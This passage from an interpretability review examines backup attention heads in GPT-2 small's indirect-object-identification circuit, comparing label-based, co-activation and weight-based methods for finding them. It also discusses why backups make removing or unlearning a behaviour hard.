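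When the main circuit is present, the bracket equals 1 for any value of b, so removing b or n changes nothing. When the main circuit is removed, the bracket equals b, so the backup supplies the whole 2 and removing it lowers "Mary" by 2. Removing n still has no effect.

Gong and colleagues prove this for numerical scores, and extending it to labels takes only a small inference. If an explainer is given only the activity of b and n on the task, it gets the same numbers for the same sentences and has no basis for labeling b and n differently. If the backup is silent until the removal, the explainer has no examples of it being active.

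Labels based on other evidence may avoid this limit, though this is also an inference. One source of evidence is text outside the task. Rushing and Nanda found that the IOI backups sometimes copy names in ordinary text while the model is undamaged, so an explainer given enough ordinary text might label them as copying heads. Another source is the weights, which show what a component would write if it became active. Ahmad and colleagues used weight-based labels to choose their true-or-false components, and most of those that could respond did. To show that the labels helped, we would also need to know how many components with unrelated labels respond. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such a label describes what a component writes, not its causal role.

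Real backups are also less hidden than the one in the proof. In the undamaged model, head 10.6 gives "Mary" 0.29 of its attention and adds 0.07 to the margin directly. After the removal, it adds 0.21. The eight documented backups give the indirect object an average of 0.19 of their attention, compared with 0.03 for other heads. A label that records where a head attends could therefore help find a backup even if the head adds almost nothing to the margin before the removal.

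### Components that are active together

Another way to nominate backups is to look for components whose activity rises and falls with that of the main circuit. This is called co-activation, and it needs no labels. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether heads that are active together form a circuit. The method has five steps:

1. For each example, record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any token.
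2. Mark the head +1 if this weight is above the head's own median, and −1 otherwise.
3. Estimate how well each head's mark predicts every other head's mark, holding the remaining heads fixed.
4. Group the heads with the strongest links.
5. Ablate one group and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

This method also uses labels. Xu sorts heads into classes by where they attend, such as the first token or the previous one, and prefers groups whose classified heads belong to the same class. Xu uses co-activation and these labels to choose a candidate group, then ablates it to test whether it matters.

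The clearest success was a group of ten heads in the first two layers of OLMo 1B. Removing the group lowered next-token prediction accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%. Removing random sets of ten heads slightly reduced the model's average loss (its prediction error). In the same model, five heads in the first layer accounted for all the damage that removing the whole layer did to the copying of repeated sequences. This success is less convincing because the undamaged model got only 1% of those examples right.

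OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP "experts", gave the opposite result. Xu found a group of 22 heads that were more strongly linked than chance would explain, but removing them improved the model's predictions. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same earlier component, even if they contribute nothing useful.

Xu also reports what looks like a sign of redundancy. Removing nine heads from Pythia 1B lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05, and Xu suggests that later components rebuilt most of the output. There is a simpler explanation for most of the gap. The loss is

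loss = log(sum over all tokens of e^logit) − logit of the right token

so for the loss to rise by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of competing tokens must therefore have fallen too, and a fall shared by every token has no effect on the probabilities. Accuracy did drop, from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but the large change in one logit isn't evidence of backups.

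### How well does co-activation find the IOI backups?

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, two signals from the undamaged model rank the documented backups about as well as CoAx does: attention to the indirect object, and a simpler version of co-activation that correlates the size of each head's output with that of the name movers. But all eight backups are in the last three layers, where only 33 of the 141 candidates are. When the ranking covers only those layers, both signals lose much of their advantage:

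| Signal | Needs a removal? | AUC, all layers | AUC, last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the indirect object | no | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | no | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Removing each head on its own | only the head itself | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| CoAx | yes | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Much of the first two signals' success comes from ruling out early heads, which a researcher could do by looking at the layer number. The signals still do better than chance within the last three layers, so they are a reasonable way to nominate candidates, though they don't help much in choosing among them.

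The knockout test shows the same weakness. It checks whether removing a method's first eight heads has the same effect as removing the documented backups. The average difference in margin was 1.79 for co-activation, worse than for CoAx (0.99) or random heads (1.24). Co-activation's first eight included three documented backups, only one fewer than CoAx's, so the other five probably account for most of the difference. Those heads clearly matter to the task, because freezing the eight at their normal outputs after the removal reduced the margin by 1.97, more than twice the reduction for CoAx's heads.

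A likely reason is that the correlation doesn't account for what a head writes. The negative name movers attend to the same name as the name movers, so their outputs should grow and shrink together even though they push the answer in opposite directions. A label that distinguishes copying from suppressing would help tell them apart.

### Heads with related weights

A third signal needs no text at all. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the directions that one head writes to with the directions that a later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, each of these is a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The projection kernel measures their overlap:

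PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The angles θ are measured between pairs of directions, one from each subspace, starting with the closest pair. PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces of this size would have a PK of about 64 × 64 / 768 ≈ 5.3. Unlike the test that swaps the weights of two heads, this calculation doesn't require running the model.

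GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 strongest links from one head's output to a later head's query, which helps determine where the later head attends. S-inhibition head 8.10 has strong links to name mover 9.6 and to backups 10.1 and 10.6. This suggests that researchers could find candidate backups by identifying the heads that supply the main circuit, then looking for other heads that read from them.

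The same 20 links include one from name mover 10.0 to 11.2, the backup whose effect grew most. The strict label would miss this backup. Another of the links connects the two negative name movers, from 10.7 to 11.10. Ahmad and colleagues found by intervention that 11.10 receives much of the name movers' signal through 10.7, so in this case the weights identified a connection that matters.

These are only a few links. A strong link shows that a later head can read an earlier head's output, but not what the later head does with it. The overlap would be the same whether head 11.2 helped after the removal or did further damage.

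### A combined procedure

Labels, co-activation and weights each miss different backups, so it makes sense to combine them to find candidates, then use a removal to test the candidates. The table shows how this could work for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. A run is one pass through the whole set of prompts, except in the first step, where it is one pass through a large collection of ordinary text.

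| Step | Runs | Language-model calls | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label all 144 heads | 1 | 144 | The explainer misses weak activity or remembers the published circuit |
| 2. Nominate heads by label, co-activation and weights | 1 | 1 | A backup has a different label from the main circuit |
| 3. Remove the three name movers | 1 | 0 | The main circuit is wrong or incomplete |
| 4. Rescore the other 141 heads with CoAx | 282 | 0 | A head's effect grows without helping the behaviour |
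| 5. Relabel the top eight from their activity in the damaged model | 1 | 8 | The label describes the damage, not the head's function |
| 6. Freeze the eight, one at a time and together | 9 | 0 | Heads that matter for other reasons also pass |
| 7. Add the confirmed heads to the removed set and repeat steps 3 to 6 | 144 | 8 | Wrong heads enter the removed set |

Two rounds take 439 runs and 161 calls. The second round needs fewer runs because the researcher can reuse each head's effect in the undamaged model and has only 133 heads left to test, assuming all eight were confirmed. The call total is based on one call per label. An agent that worked in rounds, like the one Haklay and colleagues tested, would need about 650 calls for the first step.

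For GPT-2 small, the second step saves almost no time, because scoring every head with CoAx takes about six seconds. The step is still worth doing to test the labels. A researcher could record the nominated heads before the removal, then check whether their effects grow more than those of other heads in the same layers.

Llama 3.1 8B has far more neurons than heads, but scoring every neuron for one behaviour would still take only about 45 hours on one GPU, at the speed that *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports for the model's heads. Choi and colleagues spent about $21,000 on labels for the same number of neurons, so using labels to nominate neurons would save computation only if researchers used them for many behaviours.

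The bigger difficulty with neurons is that a single neuron's growth may be too small to measure. Researchers could use labels to group neurons that seem to do the same thing, then remove each group as a unit and measure its growth. Methods for building attribution graphs already produce such groups, but the graphs leave out neurons that are inactive in the undamaged model, and the groups would have to include them.

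### Where the errors build up

The last step is the riskiest because only half of CoAx's first eight heads are documented backups. If a researcher added all eight to the removed set, the second round would start with four heads that may not belong there, and unrelated heads in that set make CoAx less accurate.

Freezing doesn't solve this, because heads that aren't backups can pass that test too. The new labels from step 5 might be a better filter. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup name movers attend more to "Mary" after the removal, so their labels should move closer to "name mover". Head 10.7 should keep its label but have less to suppress. Comparing the labels from before and after the removal could therefore separate heads that take over the job from heads that stop opposing the answer.

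Deciding where to stop in the ranking is also hard, because some heads will always show a little growth and any fixed threshold is arbitrary. Gong and colleagues tried removing the name movers with the second eight heads in CoAx's ranking. Accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 78% for the first eight, and the model's predictions on unrelated text changed about six times as much. Going further down the list can therefore pick up heads that the model needs for many tasks. A safer rule is to stop when no remaining head grows more than it does after random removals that do similar damage.

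Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but the complete procedure should be treated as untested. The IOI circuit would be a poor test, because the explainer may have memorized its backup heads from training data. A small transformer with a built-in backup would be better, because researchers would know the right answer and it would not be in the explainer's training data.

### When someone wants to remove a behaviour

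Backups have practical consequences when the aim is to make a model stop doing something. The IOI results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* show how a removal can fail:

| Heads removed | Margin left |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Three name movers | 2.29 |
| Eight documented backups | 2.27 |
| All eleven | 1.27 |

Removing only the name movers or only their documented backups leaves almost 90% of the margin. Someone who removed only the name movers might conclude that these were the wrong heads. Removing both groups does about twice as much damage as we would expect from the heads' individual effects, but half of the margin remains and the model still gets 71% of the answers right. Knowing all the documented backups is therefore not enough to remove the behaviour.

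It is easier to break the behaviour than to remove it without affecting the model's other abilities. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with GradDrop's first eight heads, accuracy fell to 18%, but predictions on unrelated text changed about five times as much as when they removed the documented backups instead. A large drop on the target task can mean that the model has lost something it also uses for other tasks.

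Changing the weights can also trigger compensation, as it did for the components that Ahmad and colleagues studied. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that further training on a task can strengthen self-repair, so a backup route might become stronger after an edit if later training rewards the behaviour.

Removal sometimes works, though. When Marks and colleagues ablated gender features, their classifier's accuracy for gender fell almost to chance. A person had judged every feature in that circuit and could remove any that seemed irrelevant to profession, so the edit didn't depend on a single main route.

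Unlearning usually means training a model to stop using some knowledge or skill. These experiments don't measure how often it leaves a backup in place. Training can change every component at once, so it might weaken the main circuit and its backups together. It might instead suppress only the final output and leave both intact. Ahmad and colleagues point out that evaluations of unlearning also use ablation to judge what a component contributes, and that self-repair can distort the result.

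A direct test would measure each component's effect on the behaviour before and after the edit, using both new prompts and the ones from training. If some of the behaviour remains and a component's effect has grown, removing that component from the edited model would show whether the remaining behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour seems to be gone, training the edited model briefly on related text could show whether the behaviour returns faster than it would emerge in a model that never had it.
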